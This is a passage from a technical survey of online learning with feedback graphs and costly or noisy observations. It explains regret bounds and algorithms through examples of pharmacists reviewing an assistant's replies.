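The two answers differ because a learner that minimises total regret uses only part of the saving to request fewer reviews and uses the rest to become more accurate. Under the budget formula, the number of reviews times the square of the excess loss is proportional to δ. When δ falls by a factor of 50, this learner's reviews and excess loss each fall by a factor of 3.7, since 3.7 × 3.7² is about 50. An operator who only needs to reach a set standard can use the whole saving to request fewer reviews.

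The number of rounds doesn't appear in the budget formula, so the same 55,000 reviews are enough for 100 million rounds, or about one review per 1,800 rounds. The number of outputs enters only through its logarithm, so with 20 representatives, a million outputs would need twice as many reviews as a thousand. Greater accuracy increases the number of reviews much faster, because halving the permitted excess quadruples it.

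These figures depend on a good choice of representatives. In the worst case for 1,000 outputs, the greedy set can be 7.9 times as large as the smallest one, which raises the number of reviews needed for a fixed accuracy target from 55,000 to 437,000. The operator can still calculate the guarantee in advance by replacing δ with the size of the set found.

Choosing representatives with unequal probabilities can reduce the number of reviews. With the weights from Chen and colleagues' linear program, the fractional number δ\* replaces δ, which reduces reviews by a quarter in the earlier example of three overlapping checks.

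The number of reviews in this scheme is random, with a standard deviation of about 230 in the example. Setting the expected number 700 below the budget makes an overrun very unlikely and hardly changes the guarantee. The reviews also have to be spread over the whole run, because if the losses can change, doing 55,000 reviews at the start gives no guarantee about later rounds.

In label-efficient prediction, a learner can request feedback only a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) studied the learner's regret in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, give minimax rates for two versions of the problem with m requests over T rounds. If each request reveals the losses of all K actions, the regret is of order T√((ln K)/m). If each request reveals only the loss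 of the action used, the regret is of order T√(K/m).

Both rates follow from treating the m rounds with feedback as a random sample of the whole game. With full information, regret over m rounds is of order √(m ln K). Each sampled round represents T/m rounds, so regret over the whole game is of order T√(ln K/m).

The bound for representatives lies between these rates. For 1,000 outputs and an excess of 0.1, ignoring constants, the learner needs about 690 requests if each reveals every loss, 13,800 with 20 representatives and 100,000 if each reveals one loss. The last two figures differ by a factor of about 7. Comparing the same algorithm with and without sharing gives a factor of 50, because its bound contains ln K in both cases. Audibert and Bubeck's algorithm avoids this logarithm when there is no sharing, so an operator deciding whether to invest in finding related outputs should expect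 a reduction in requests closer to 7-fold than 50-fold in this example.

Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, consider a budget for each round, which lets the learner observe M of the K losses. Their algorithm has a regret of order √((K/M)T ln K). Since the total number of reviews is m = MT, this is the budget formula with K in place of δ. Again ignoring constants, for 1,000 outputs and a million rounds, the regret is about 83,000 with one review per round and about 26,000 with ten. With 20 representatives and one review per round, the budget formula gives about 12,000.

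Reviewing at a fixed rate can waste reviews when the problem turns out to be easy. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, presents a method for binary prediction that decides in each round whether to request the true label. It can use far fewer labels than standard methods when the problem is easy, while still requesting enough in the worst case to keep the regret optimal.

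### A price for each review

*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) contrasts review budgets, which limit the learner from outside, with prices, which put the cost of a review on the same scale as the losses. If each review costs c and doesn't affect the user, the first term of the regret bound becomes cγT, and the optimal bound becomes 3(cδ ln K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). In the example, lowering the price from 1 to 0.1 reduces the bound from 155,000 to 72,000 and raises the number of reviews from 51,700 to about 240,000.

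If the experts prefer to work in batches, the learner can instead review all 20 representatives together in a twentieth as many rounds. The number of reviews stays the same, and so does the bound, because the learner observes each loss just as often.

For outputs that reveal nothing about one another, Seldin and colleagues prove a regret of order

$$(cK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T\ln K}$$

and show that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. As the price tends to zero, only the second term remains, which is the full-information rate. The learner can then afford to observe every loss in every round. For 1,000 outputs and a million rounds, the first term is about 19,000 at a price of 0.001 and about 1,900 at a price of one millionth, where it is smaller than the second term of 2,600.

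If the experts can do at most one review per round, that cap limits how much a lower price can reduce regret. With 20 representatives, the optimal γ reaches 1 when the price c falls to about 0.012. Below that price, the learner should request a review in every round, and its regret is at most cT + 2√(δT ln K). This bound falls to about 23,500 as c approaches zero.

When reviews are free, a learner can review every output it uses, which gives regret of order √(αT), up to logarithms. The graph of reviewed and unreviewed copies is still weakly observable, so the theorem of Alon and colleagues puts it in the T^(2/3) class. The theorem's lower bound doesn't carry over because, as noted above, its proof makes the revealing actions much worse than a reviewed copy can be when the price of a review is low.

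*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that takes one action per round and can pay c to see its reward. The paper proves that regret over T rounds, including these fees, is at least of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

The proof of the lower bound balances the fees for finding a slightly better output against the loss from missing it, much like the earlier argument for weakly observable graphs. Its constants are small, so for 12 outputs, 10,000 rounds and a price of 0.1, the lower bound on regret is only about 15.

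Unlike Tucker and colleagues' bound, the one from Seldin and colleagues grows with the number of outputs, and it also covers groups of related outputs. If all the outputs in a group have identical losses, a review that reveals the whole group gives no more information than a review of one output. With 20 groups, the problem is then equivalent to one with 20 unrelated outputs, and the regret is at least of order (20c)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For c = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 27,000, compared with the upper bound of 155,000. So for separate groups, the regret does depend on δ, even when reviewed and unreviewed copies have tied losses.

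Schur, Lago and Fiez show in *The Price of Knowledge* that when losses come from fixed distributions, the learner in Tucker and colleagues' model can do all its reviewing first and then use a single action for the remaining rounds. Any strategy can be converted into one of this form without increasing expected regret. Rounds without a review teach the learner nothing, so it can postpone them all until it has finished reviewing. It then picks one action at random from those it would have used in the postponed rounds, which gives the same average loss.

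Tucker and colleagues' Fixed-N rule calculates in advance how many rounds to review before stopping. If the underlying algorithm has a regret of at most B√n over n reviewed rounds, then regret plus fees over T rounds, at a price of c per review, is at most about cn + TB/√n. This bound is smallest when n is (TB/2c)^(2/3). For graph A, the bound for Exp3-SET gives B = 3.86. With 10,000 rounds and a price of 0.1, the pharmacists would review the first 3,340 replies and then stop. The bound on regret plus fees is then about 1,000, compared with 1,386 if they reviewed every reply.

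A second rule from the same paper, Worth-it-Width, stops reviewing when the possible improvement no longer justifies the cost. Telling apart two outputs whose average losses differ by Δ takes a number of reviews proportional to 1/Δ², while choosing the worse one for all T rounds adds ΔT to the total loss. Below a certain Δ, the reviews would cost more than the loss they could prevent. For 12 outputs, 10,000 rounds, a price of 0.1 per review and a 5 percent failure probability, this threshold is 0.107. The learner can stop once it's confident that no other output is better than its current choice by more than that.

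Tucker and colleagues compared these rules in simulations with two actions. Fixed-N gave consistent results, but it requested the same number of reviews however easy the problem was. An earlier heuristic from *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) stopped requesting reviews sooner but was much more likely to settle on the worse action. Settling on the worse action did little harm in short runs or when the two actions were almost equally good.

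An operator who doesn't know whether losses are stable can use the algorithm in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*. It keeps Seldin and colleagues' worst-case rate and has regret of order K ln K ln T/Δ² when the losses come from fixed distributions and c is at most 1. For 12 outputs, a gap Δ of 0.1 and a price c of 0.1, the second guarantee is better than the first only after about six million rounds, ignoring constants.

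Some reviews cost more than others, since a pharmacist can check a referral much faster than a long explanation of drug interactions. The total cost of reviewing every representative once then replaces cδ in the regret bound. The operator should therefore look for the cheapest set that covers every output, which may not be the smallest. Suppose 19 representatives cost 0.1 each to review and the twentieth costs 5, for a total of 6.9. If five other reviews at 0.1 each reveal the same losses as the expensive one, replacing it with them lowers the total to 2.4 and the regret bound by about 30 percent.

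Schur and colleagues develop this idea for actions with correlated rewards, where reviewing one action gives only partial information about another. One of their algorithms weighs how much each observation could improve the final choice against its price. When they raised the price of observing a single action in simulations with 50 actions, the algorithm's regret hardly changed, because the algorithm could learn about that action from cheaper ones nearby. They also ran Tucker and colleagues' rules with the highest price applied to every action, and the regret of those rules kept rising.

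### Finding the best output and then stopping

When all reviewing happens before deployment, the operator only needs to identify the best output with a small chance of error. Russo, Song and Pacchiano study this problem in *Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs*, assuming that the losses come from fixed distributions.

They show that the necessary number of reviews depends on how often the learner observes each output, rather than on how often it chooses it. Suppose the losses are normally distributed with standard deviation λ, the learner observes output u in a fraction m(u) of its reviews, and output u is worse than the best output, b, by Δ(u) on average. For a small error probability p, the minimum expected number of reviews is about ln(1/p) times

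$$\min_{\text{review plans}}\ \max_{u \ne b}\ \left(\frac{1}{m(u)} + \frac{1}{m(b)}\right)\frac{2\lambda^2}{\Delta(u)^2}$$

The maximum is set by the output hardest to distinguish from the best one, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing the reviews among the outputs.

For the 1,000 outputs in 20 groups, suppose λ is ½, every other output is 0.1 worse than the best, and the permitted error probability is 0.001. The best plan gives about 19 percent of the reviews to the group with the best output and divides the rest equally among the other groups. It needs about 9,900 reviews. Without sharing, the minimum is about 366,000, or 37 times as many.

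The saving is smaller at lower confidence. Chen, He and Zhang proved that finding a nearly best action in separate groups with a 5 percent chance of error takes at least on the order of Σ ln(m + 1)/ε² reviews, where m is the size of each group and ε is the permitted gap from the best action. The logarithms sum to 79 for 20 groups of 50 and 693 for 1,000 groups of one, a ratio of about 9. One review still reveals 50 losses, but in a group of 50 outputs, one is more likely to look good by chance. This matters less when the operator requires such high confidence that each comparison already needs many reviews.

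Russo and colleagues also derive a simpler upper bound from α, δ and the number of self-loops, but it barely reflects the benefit of groups. In this example, the bound's graph factor is 953, compared with 1,000 if every output has only a self-loop. Solving the minimisation directly is therefore better, and the problem is convex.

The best review plan depends on the gaps, which the operator doesn't know at the start. Russo and colleagues' algorithm, TaS-FG, estimates them as it goes:

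1. It calculates the plan that would be best if the current estimates were correct.
2. It reviews the output that is furthest behind its share under the plans so far, unless some output has had very few reviews, in which case that one goes first.
3. It updates the estimates and stops once the evidence for the leading output passes a threshold.

As the permitted error probability approaches zero, the number of reviews TaS-FG needs matches the lower bound. In simulations on several small graphs with an error probability of about 0.001, TaS-FG performed well and Exp3.G needed more reviews. This is unsurprising, because Exp3.G is designed to avoid using bad outputs even when they are informative.

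When the only aim is to learn, choosing a bad action is penalized no more than choosing a good one, so missing self-loops matter much less here than they do for regret. When Russo and colleagues gradually weakened the self-loops in a star with five actions, the number of observations needed changed smoothly, with no jump like the one in regret from √T to T^(2/3).

The operator needs to record which outputs each review covered. Suppose a pass counts as 1, and both a fail and a missing verdict count as 0. An output that always passes but is reviewed half the time then produces the same data as one that is always reviewed and passes half the time. Russo and colleagues prove that if the learner can't tell a missing observation from a zero, it can't identify the best action from pass-or-fail results, however many observations it collects.

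## When the relations change or are not known in advance

If the actions are policies, the edges change from question to question, because two policies reveal each other's losses only when they give the same reply. The regret the learner can achieve then depends on when it sees the edges.

In the informed setting, the learner sees the round's graph before it chooses. The pharmacists' system is informed if it generates and compares all 12 replies before picking one. In the uninformed setting, the learner sees the graph only after it chooses, for example because the system generates the other 11 replies later. If the graph is hidden, the learner sees only the losses that its choice reveals.

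*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) gives an example of a hidden graph. If a seller posts a price of 8 and the buyer accepts, the seller knows that the buyer would also have accepted 5. Importance weighting divides the observed loss for 5 by the probability of observing it, which is the probability of posting a price between 5 and the most the buyer would pay. The seller doesn't know that maximum, so they can't calculate the probability.

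The table gives the best possible regret in each case, up to logarithmic factors. In the first two rows, α and δ are averages over the rounds. In the third, α is the largest value in any round.

| What the learner sees | Strongly observable graphs | Weakly observable graphs |
|---|---|---|
| The graph, before choosing | √(αT) | δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
| The graph, after choosing | √(αT) | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
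| Only the revealed losses, which come from fixed distributions and don't depend on the graphs | √(αT) | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
| Only the revealed losses, when an adversary sets losses and graphs together | √(KT) with all self-loops, otherwise T | T |

### Graphs that change every round

Alon and colleagues show that Exp3.G can handle a different strongly observable graph in every round, with the average α over the rounds replacing α in the regret bound. The algorithm uses the graph only after the choice, to compute the probability P(i) of observing each loss. Seeing the graph before the choice doesn't improve the rate.

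If graph A describes 9,000 of the pharmacists' 10,000 questions and all 12 replies differ on the other 1,000, the average α is 3.9, and √(αT) rises only from 173 to 197. Luo and colleagues' single-run guarantee also covers changing graphs, even if an adversary picks each one in response to the learner's earlier choices. Zhang and colleagues' small-loss guarantee applies to a fixed graph that the learner knows.

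Weakly observable graphs are harder because the learner has to explore through particular actions. An informed learner can find a new dominating set in every round and explore within it, so the average δ replaces δ in the regret bound. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, a million rounds and 20 representatives, the bound was 155,000. If half the questions needed 60 representatives instead, the average would rise to 40 and the bound to about 195,000.

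An uninformed learner can't do this. Alon and colleagues prove that its regret can be of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) even if δ is 1 in every round. In their construction, every action reveals the losses of all actions except action 1. Only one action also reveals the loss of action 1, and the adversary picks that action at random from actions 3 to K in each round. The losses are those of the earlier lower bound for weakly observable graphs, where action 1 is better or worse than action 2 by ε and all other actions have a loss of 1.

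The learner again has to observe the loss of action 1 about 1/ε² times. An informed learner sees which action reveals this loss and plays it 1/ε² times. An uninformed learner has to guess and is right only once in K − 2 attempts, so it needs about K/ε² bad choices. Setting K/ε² equal to εT, the regret from not finding the better action, gives ε = (K/T)^(1/3) and regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For 1,000 actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants, this regret is 100,000, compared with 10,000 for the informed learner.

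The uninformed learner can match this rate by exploring uniformly over all K actions. Uniform exploration is sometimes as good as choosing representatives. Suppose 1,000 outputs always form 20 groups of 50, but the groups change with every question. Reviewing a random output then reveals any given loss with probability 50/1,000, or 1 in 20, the same as reviewing a random representative. But if one group has 981 outputs and the other 19 outputs are each in a group of their own, reviewing a random output reveals the loss of a given lone output with probability only 1/1,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a random representative. Generating all the outputs before choosing which to review is therefore most useful when the groups are very unequal in size.

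### Graphs that stay hidden

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an adversary sets both the losses and the hidden graphs, the learner can do no better than under bandit feedback, even when each choice reveals almost all the losses. In their construction, one of the K outputs is slightly better than the rest. Its loss is 1 with probability ½ − ε and 0 otherwise, while the loss of each ordinary output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An edge to an ordinary output is missing with probability 2ε, regardless of the loss. An edge to the better output can be missing only when that output's loss is 0, in which case it is missing with probability of almost 4ε.

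The missing observations of the better output are therefore all zeros, and there are just enough of them to cancel its advantage. Whenever the learner uses another output, it sees a loss of 0 for the better output with probability ½ − ε, a loss of 1 with probability ½ − ε, and nothing with probability 2ε. These probabilities are the same for every ordinary output it isn't using, so the learner can identify the better output only by using it, as in a bandit problem.

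For 1,000 outputs and a million rounds, ε is about 0.004, so each choice reveals about 992 losses, and α is at most 9. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 31,600 when the learner never sees the graphs, compared with at most 3,000 if it saw each graph after choosing. In the second case, the learner would know that every choice reveals the better output's loss when that loss is 1, so it would divide those losses by an observation probability of 1 and get the correct average of ½ − ε.

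Reviewers could easily create a similar bias. Suppose the pharmacists mention a related reply every time they notice an error in it, but only half the time when it is fine. If that reply fails 10 percent of the time, about 18 percent of its recorded verdicts will be failures.

Without guaranteed self-loops, the problem can become impossible, even if every graph is strongly observable. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with two actions. One always has a loss of ½, and the other has an average loss of either 3/8 or 5/8. Whichever action the learner chooses, it sees a loss of 0 for the second action with probability 3/8, a loss of 1 with probability 3/8, and nothing with probability 1/4. The missing losses are all 0 if the average is 3/8 and all 1 if it is 5/8. Even knowing which losses are missing, no algorithm can tell the two cases apart, so its regret is at least T/16 in one of them.

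The rate of √(αT) returns if the losses come from fixed distributions and are independent of the graphs. Independence matters because the losses in the construction with one better output also come from fixed distributions. If a loss's value doesn't affect whether the learner sees it, the observed losses are a fair sample, and the learner can average them without knowing the observation probabilities.

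It still has to collect observations of all the outputs efficiently without seeing the graph. Cohen and colleagues do this with a procedure called AlphaSample:

1. List all the outputs that are still candidates.
2. Use one of the listed outputs at random, and remove from the list every output whose loss this reveals.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

On graph A, this takes exactly three rounds. In general, each use removes on average at least 1/(2α) of the outputs on the list, because a graph with a small independence number must have many edges (Turán's theorem). The expected number of rounds is therefore at most 10α ln K, even if the graph changes every round.

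The learner runs AlphaSample repeatedly until it has estimated every candidate's average loss to within a permitted error. It then discards candidates clearly worse than the best one, halves the permitted error and starts again. It doesn't need to know α. For long games, its regret is of order ln T times the sum of 1/gap over roughly the α ln K outputs whose average losses are closest to the best, because these outputs may all be unrelated.

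### Edges that appear at random

Between a graph that the learner sees and one that an adversary hides, there is the case where each edge appears with some probability, independently of the losses. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, this probability is the same for all edges. Kocák, Neu and Valko (2016), in *Online learning with Erdős-Rényi side-observation graphs*, study a learner that always sees its own loss and sees each other loss with probability r. If r is known, the probability of observing output i's loss is

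$$P(i) = p(i) + (1 - p(i))\,r$$

where p(i) is the probability of using output i. The regret is then of order √((T/r) ln K), so 1/r takes the place of K. If the pharmacists can look at half of the other drafts, chosen at random, 2 replaces 12.

If r is unknown but fixed, the learner can estimate it by the share of past side observations that appeared. This doesn't work if r changes every round, perhaps because some days are busier than others. Kocák and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3-Res, estimates 1/P(i) without estimating r. It uses the fact that an event with probability P takes 1/P attempts on average to happen for the first time. The algorithm puts all the outputs except i and the one it used in random order. It goes through them, tossing a simulated coin for each that comes up heads with probability p(i), and stops at the first output where the coin comes up heads or whose loss it observed.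 It then multiplies i's observed loss by the number of outputs it went through. If it stops at the second output, an observed loss of 0.6 becomes an estimate of 1.2. With r = ½ and p(i) = 0.1, dividing by the exact P(i) would give 0.6/0.55 = 1.09.

The guarantee requires r to be at least ln T/(2K − 2) in every round, so each choice must reveal on average at least ½ ln T other losses, or 4.6 for 10,000 rounds. When this condition held in simulations with 50 actions and 500 rounds, Exp3-Res did about as well as a version that knew r. When r was close to zero, it did slightly worse than Exp3, which ignores side observations.

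Real relations are unlikely to be equally reliable. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) gives every edge, including self-loops, its own fixed but unknown probability of appearing. Its method ignores edges whose probability is below a threshold ε. A lower threshold keeps more edges, which reduces α, but the learner waits longer for the rare ones to appear. With the best threshold, the regret is of order √((α/ε)T) if the remaining graph is strongly observable and (δ/ε)^(1/3)T^(2/3) if it is weakly observable. The learner gets the better of the two rates, and no algorithm can improve on them in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

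Suppose that on graph A a review always reveals the chosen wording's loss and reveals each of the other three wordings' losses with probability ½. Setting ε = 1 keeps only the self-loops and gives α/ε = 12. Setting ε = ½ keeps all the edges and gives α/ε = 3/0.5 = 6, so the rate falls by about 30 percent. If the probability were 0.2, keeping all the edges would give α/ε = 15, which is worse than the 12 from self-loops alone.

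The EdgeCatcher algorithm first plays all the actions in turn and counts how often each edge appears. It stops when the number of rounds used for this reaches the regret it can guarantee with the edges found so far. It then divides the remaining rounds into blocks and plays one action throughout each block, long enough for every edge it kept to appear at least once. It averages the losses it sees in a block to estimate the losses for the whole block, then runs Exp3.G, treating each block as a single round with a fixed graph.

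This algorithm is impractical for small problems. With 12 actions, 10,000 rounds, and the constants from the proof, it must go through all the actions 702 times, which takes 8,424 rounds, before it can accept even an edge that always appears.

If the learner can see the whole graph after each round, including edges from actions it didn't choose, Esposito and colleagues' algorithm can estimate the edge probabilities while controlling regret. It replaces each unknown probability with a cautious estimate that is probably too high, which keeps the loss estimates from becoming too large. This helps when only a few observations are unreliable. Suppose 12 outputs reveal only their own losses, 11 of them always and one in 10 percent of rounds. In the regret bound, the factor multiplying T falls from 12/0.1 = 120 to 11 + 1/0.1 = 21.

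Ghari and Shen (2021), in *Online Learning with Uncertain Feedback Graphs*, tested how much the edge probabilities matter. They trained nine predictors on each of four datasets and let a learner choose among them, with each loss visible a quarter of the time. On air-quality data, the mean squared error was 0.0087 for Exp3 and 0.0064 for an algorithm that treated every edge as certain. It fell to 0.0046 when the learner estimated the probabilities from its own counts, and to 0.0041 when it knew them. The ranking was the same on the other three datasets. Exp3-Res did worse than Exp3 on three of the four, but this wasn't a fair test because its guarantee would have required a probability of nearly 0.6 and assumes that the learner always sees its own loss.

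### What to record at each review

All the methods that use importance weighting need P(i) for every loss that a review reveals. When edges are random, this is

$$P(i) = \sum_j p(j)\,r(j,i)$$

where p(j) is the probability of choosing output j and r(j,i) is the probability that choosing j reveals the loss of i. It isn't enough to record the chosen output, its probability and the verdicts. For each review, the log should contain:

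- the probabilities of choosing each of the K outputs in that round, including any exploration
- for every output whose loss the review revealed, all the other outputs that would have revealed it too
- a separate entry for outputs that nobody judged, so that a missing verdict doesn't count as a pass
- the probability that the reviewer would judge each related output, if this was left to chance

Dividing by the probability of the chosen output instead of P(i) makes the estimates wrong on average. On graph A, each of four wordings reveals the loss of a given wording. Each of the four adds its probability × loss/probability, or the loss itself, to the average estimate, which is therefore four times the true loss. This error would make outputs with many relatives look worse than outputs with few.

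When the outputs come from policies, the operator can find the edges even after the review by storing the question and running every policy on it. This takes computing time but no expert time, and it turns a hidden graph into an uninformed one. If the learner reviews only some outputs, running the policies before the review makes the setting informed, which can improve the rate for weakly observable graphs.

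The edges are harder to reconstruct when they depend on what a reviewer happened to notice. The safest solution is for software to pick the related outputs at random before the reviewer reads anything, and for the reviewer to record a verdict on each one, including passes. The operator then knows the edge probabilities, and they can't depend on the verdicts.

Known probabilities also make rare edges useful. Suppose the reviewer on graph A always judges the chosen wording and judges each of the other three with probability r. The sum Q in Exp3-SET's regret bound is then at most 12/(1 + 3r). Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 772 for r = 0, 610 for r = 0.2, 488 for r = 0.5 and 386 for r = 1. At r = 0.2, an average of only 0.6 extra verdicts per round lowers the bound by about a fifth.

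## When a review reveals a related loss only approximately

Most of the theorems so far assume that an edge reveals a loss exactly. In practice, reading one reply usually gives only a rough idea of how good the related ones are. Suppose a program uses each reviewed reply to grade the replies related to it. If its grades are too low about as often as they are too high, the errors are noise, and the average of many grades will be close to the truth. But if the program copies the expert's verdict to a related reply that is slightly worse, the grade will be too favourable. This error is bias, and averaging more grades doesn't reduce it.

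### Noisy grades

Kocák, Neu and Valko (2016), in *Online learning with noisy side observations*, give every edge a weight s between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of the observation. When the learner uses output i, it observes the following for each output j:

$$c(j) = s(i,j)\,\ell(j) + \big(1 - s(i,j)\big)\,\xi(j)$$

Here ξ is random noise that averages zero and never exceeds a known size R. With a weight of 1 the learner sees the exact loss, and with a weight of 0 it sees only noise. The learner always sees the exact loss of the output it used. It sees the weights only after choosing, and they can change from round to round. The paper's example is a solar panel whose sensors give a rough idea of how much power other orientations would produce.

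The grading program fits this model if its errors are symmetric. Suppose a good reply has a loss of 0, a bad one has a loss of 1, and the program is wrong with probability q in both cases. The grade minus q then averages (1 − 2q) × loss, so the weight is 1 − 2q. A program that is right 95 percent of the time has a weight of 0.9, and one that is right 65 percent of the time has a weight of 0.3.

To recover the loss, the learner has to divide the observation by s, which multiplies its variance by 1/s². So it takes about 1/s² noisy observations to match one exact verdict, or 11 observations at a weight of 0.3. This is the reason for the square in the effective independence number:

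$$\alpha^* = \min_{s}\ \frac{\alpha(s)}{s^2}$$

In this formula, α(s) is the independence number of the graph containing only the edges of weight at least s. As with the threshold for random edges, a lower s isn't always better, because the formula then treats every kept edge as no better than the worst one. Kocák and colleagues prove that regret of order √(α\*T) is possible, up to logarithmic factors.

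Suppose 100 outputs fall into 10 groups of 10, and the program's grades have a weight of 0.9 inside a group and 0.3 across groups. A threshold of 1 keeps only the self-loops, so α(s)/s² is 100. A threshold of 0.9 removes the edges between groups and gives 10/0.81 = 12.3. A threshold of 0.3 keeps every edge, so α(s) is 1 and the ratio is 1/0.09 = 11.1. The minimum, α\*, is 11.1. Over 10,000 rounds and ignoring constants, the regret is about 333, compared with 1,000 under bandit feedback. The 0.3 threshold is only slightly better than the 0.9 threshold here, and 0.9 would be better if the weight across groups were below 0.285.

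### Weighting observations by their quality

One way to use these grades is to discard all edges below a threshold and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. Kocák and colleagues show that this achieves the √(α\*T) rate with the right threshold. But finding that threshold can require computing up to K² independence numbers, which is impractical for large graphs.

Their main algorithm, Exp3-WIX, needs no threshold. It is a version of Exp3-IX that estimates the loss of each output i as

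$$x(i) = \frac{s(I,i)\; c(i)}{\sum_j p(j)\,s(j,i)^2 + \gamma}$$

where I is the output the learner used and γ is the small constant from Exp3-IX. A simpler estimate would divide c(i) by Σ p(j)s(j,i). This would also be right on average, but observations that are almost pure noise would enter it at full strength. Multiplying c(i) by its weight shrinks them.

The difference is largest when the learner rarely uses output i. Suppose it uses output i in 0.1 percent of rounds and another output in the rest, and the edge from that output to i has a weight of 0.01. Suppose also that i has a loss of 1, γ is 0, and ξ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the learner ignores the side observations, the average square of its estimate of i's loss is about 1,000. The simpler estimate raises this to about 8,100, which is worse than ignoring the side observations, while Exp3-WIX lowers it to about 910.

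The multiplier is s because the proof has to bound the average square of the estimate, and the bound holds only for powers of s of at least 1. Higher powers throw away more information than necessary.

In the example with 100 outputs, Exp3-WIX does better than α\* would indicate. The sum Q in its regret bound now has the squared weights in its denominators, and it is at most 6.1 for any choice of the learner's probabilities. This limit is about half of α\* because the algorithm combines the strong and weak edges, while α\* counts them all at the threshold. The constants in the bound are less favourable. If the noise term in each observation is at most 1, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 2,600, compared with about 3,030 for Exp3, which doesn't use any grades.

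The effective independence number α\* is never larger than K, so noisy observations can't make the guaranteed rate worse than under bandit feedback, apart from logarithmic factors. If every weight is at least s, α\* is at most 1/s², however many outputs there are. For example, if a program graded every output with 65 percent accuracy, α\* would be at most about 11, even with a million outputs.

Kocák and colleagues also computed α\* for graphs with random weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, α\* grew only logarithmically with the number of actions, K. When they were drawn uniformly between 0 and ½, α\* grew in proportion to K until the graph was fairly large. An edge with a weight s below 1/√K can't help, because 1/s² is larger than K.

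For sensors on a grid in the unit square, with weights of 1/(1 + distance²), the reported α\* levels off at roughly 30 as the grid becomes finer. That number is puzzling because no two points in the square are more than √2 apart, so the weights as stated are at least 1/3 and α\* should be at most 9. Either way, adding more sensors eventually stops making the problem harder.

The experiments used 25 actions in a 5 × 5 grid, with losses that drifted randomly over 5,000 rounds. Exp3-WIX did consistently well, and Exp3 did significantly worse. The threshold method did well only at moderate thresholds, although the threshold that minimises α(s)/s² was 1. A cruder method, which treated every observation above the threshold as exact, also did well at moderate thresholds despite its bias. This cruder method has no guarantee, but its results suggest that a small bias may be tolerable in a short game.

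### Noise when losses are stable

*Online Learning with Gaussian Payoffs and Side Observations* (Wu, Szepesvári and György, 2015) studies a similar model in which rewards come from fixed normal distributions. Each choice gives an observation of every action's reward. The observation's mean is that action's mean reward, and its variance depends on both the chosen action and the observed one. The learner knows these variances in advance, and an infinite variance means that the choice reveals nothing about the observed action.

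If every variance is finite, a learner that always picks the action with the best average so far has regret below a constant, however long the game lasts. It can't get stuck on a bad action, because every choice also gives it information about the better ones. This bound applies to the 100 outputs if their losses are stable, since even the weakest edges have a weight of 0.3. But the constant can be too large to help much over 10,000 rounds, because telling apart two outputs whose average losses differ by 0.01 takes on the order of 28,000 observations at that weight.

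The lower bounds of Wu and colleagues resemble those for exact feedback when some pairs reveal nothing and all other observations have standard deviation σ. In long enough games, regret is at least of order σ√(αT) if the graph is strongly observable and, up to logarithmic factors, (σT)^(2/3)δ^(1/3) if it is weakly observable. Doubling σ doubles the first bound and raises the second by 59 percent.

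If every edge, including the self-loops, has the same weight s, then σ is proportional to 1/s and the first bound becomes √(αT/s²). This matches √(α\*T), so α\* is the right measure for such graphs. Kocák and colleagues left open whether this also holds when the weights differ.

Wu and colleagues gave algorithms only for the case where all useful observations are equally noisy. *Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations* (Atsidakou, Papadigenopoulos and colleagues, 2025) solved the general case for very long games. The learner averages all its observations of an action, weighting each by 1/variance. An expert's verdict with a standard deviation of ½ gets a weight of 4, while a corrected grade with a standard deviation of 1.67 gets a weight of 0.36. The sum of these weights, rather than the number of observations, measures how much the learner knows about the action.

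A linear program then finds how to collect enough information about every action while adding the least loss. The program depends on the gaps between the actions' average losses, which the learner has to estimate as it goes. Whenever its current estimates indicate that it has enough information, the learner chooses the action that looks best. Otherwise, it either takes the most precise observations available to improve those estimates or follows the program's plan. The model allows for cases where the most precise observation of an action comes from choosing a different one.

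### Copied verdicts

Suppose that when the pharmacists review one wording on graph A, the system copies the verdict to the other three wordings of the same answer. All four then always get the same loss estimate, so the learner can find the best answer but can't tell which of its wordings is best. If the wordings have average losses of 0.20, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24, the learner will average 0.22 even when it has found the best answer. Compared with always using the best wording, this adds 200 to the regret over 10,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million.

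When the learner copies losses between neighbours, the average estimate for an output mixes its own loss with its neighbours' losses. If the expected losses of neighbours differ by at most ε in every round, each estimate is off by at most ε on average. This error affects the estimated losses of both the learner and the best output, so the regret bound for Exp3-SET increases by at most 2εT over T rounds.

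For graph A and 10,000 rounds, the bound becomes 386 + 20,000ε. With ε = 0.01 it is 586, which is still lower than Exp3's 772 without sharing. Above about ε = 0.019, copying no longer improves the guarantee. Over a million rounds, copying gives a worse guarantee even at ε = 0.01, with a bound of about 23,900 compared with about 7,700 for Exp3.

In *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026) analyse a more flexible version for rewards that come from fixed distributions. Each edge has a rule that converts feedback on one action into an estimate of another action's reward, and the learner knows this rule to within ε. For example, if quotations from the leaflet fail 5 percentage points more often than direct answers, the system can add 0.05 to the loss of a direct answer to estimate the loss of a quotation. Only the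 error in that correction counts towards ε.

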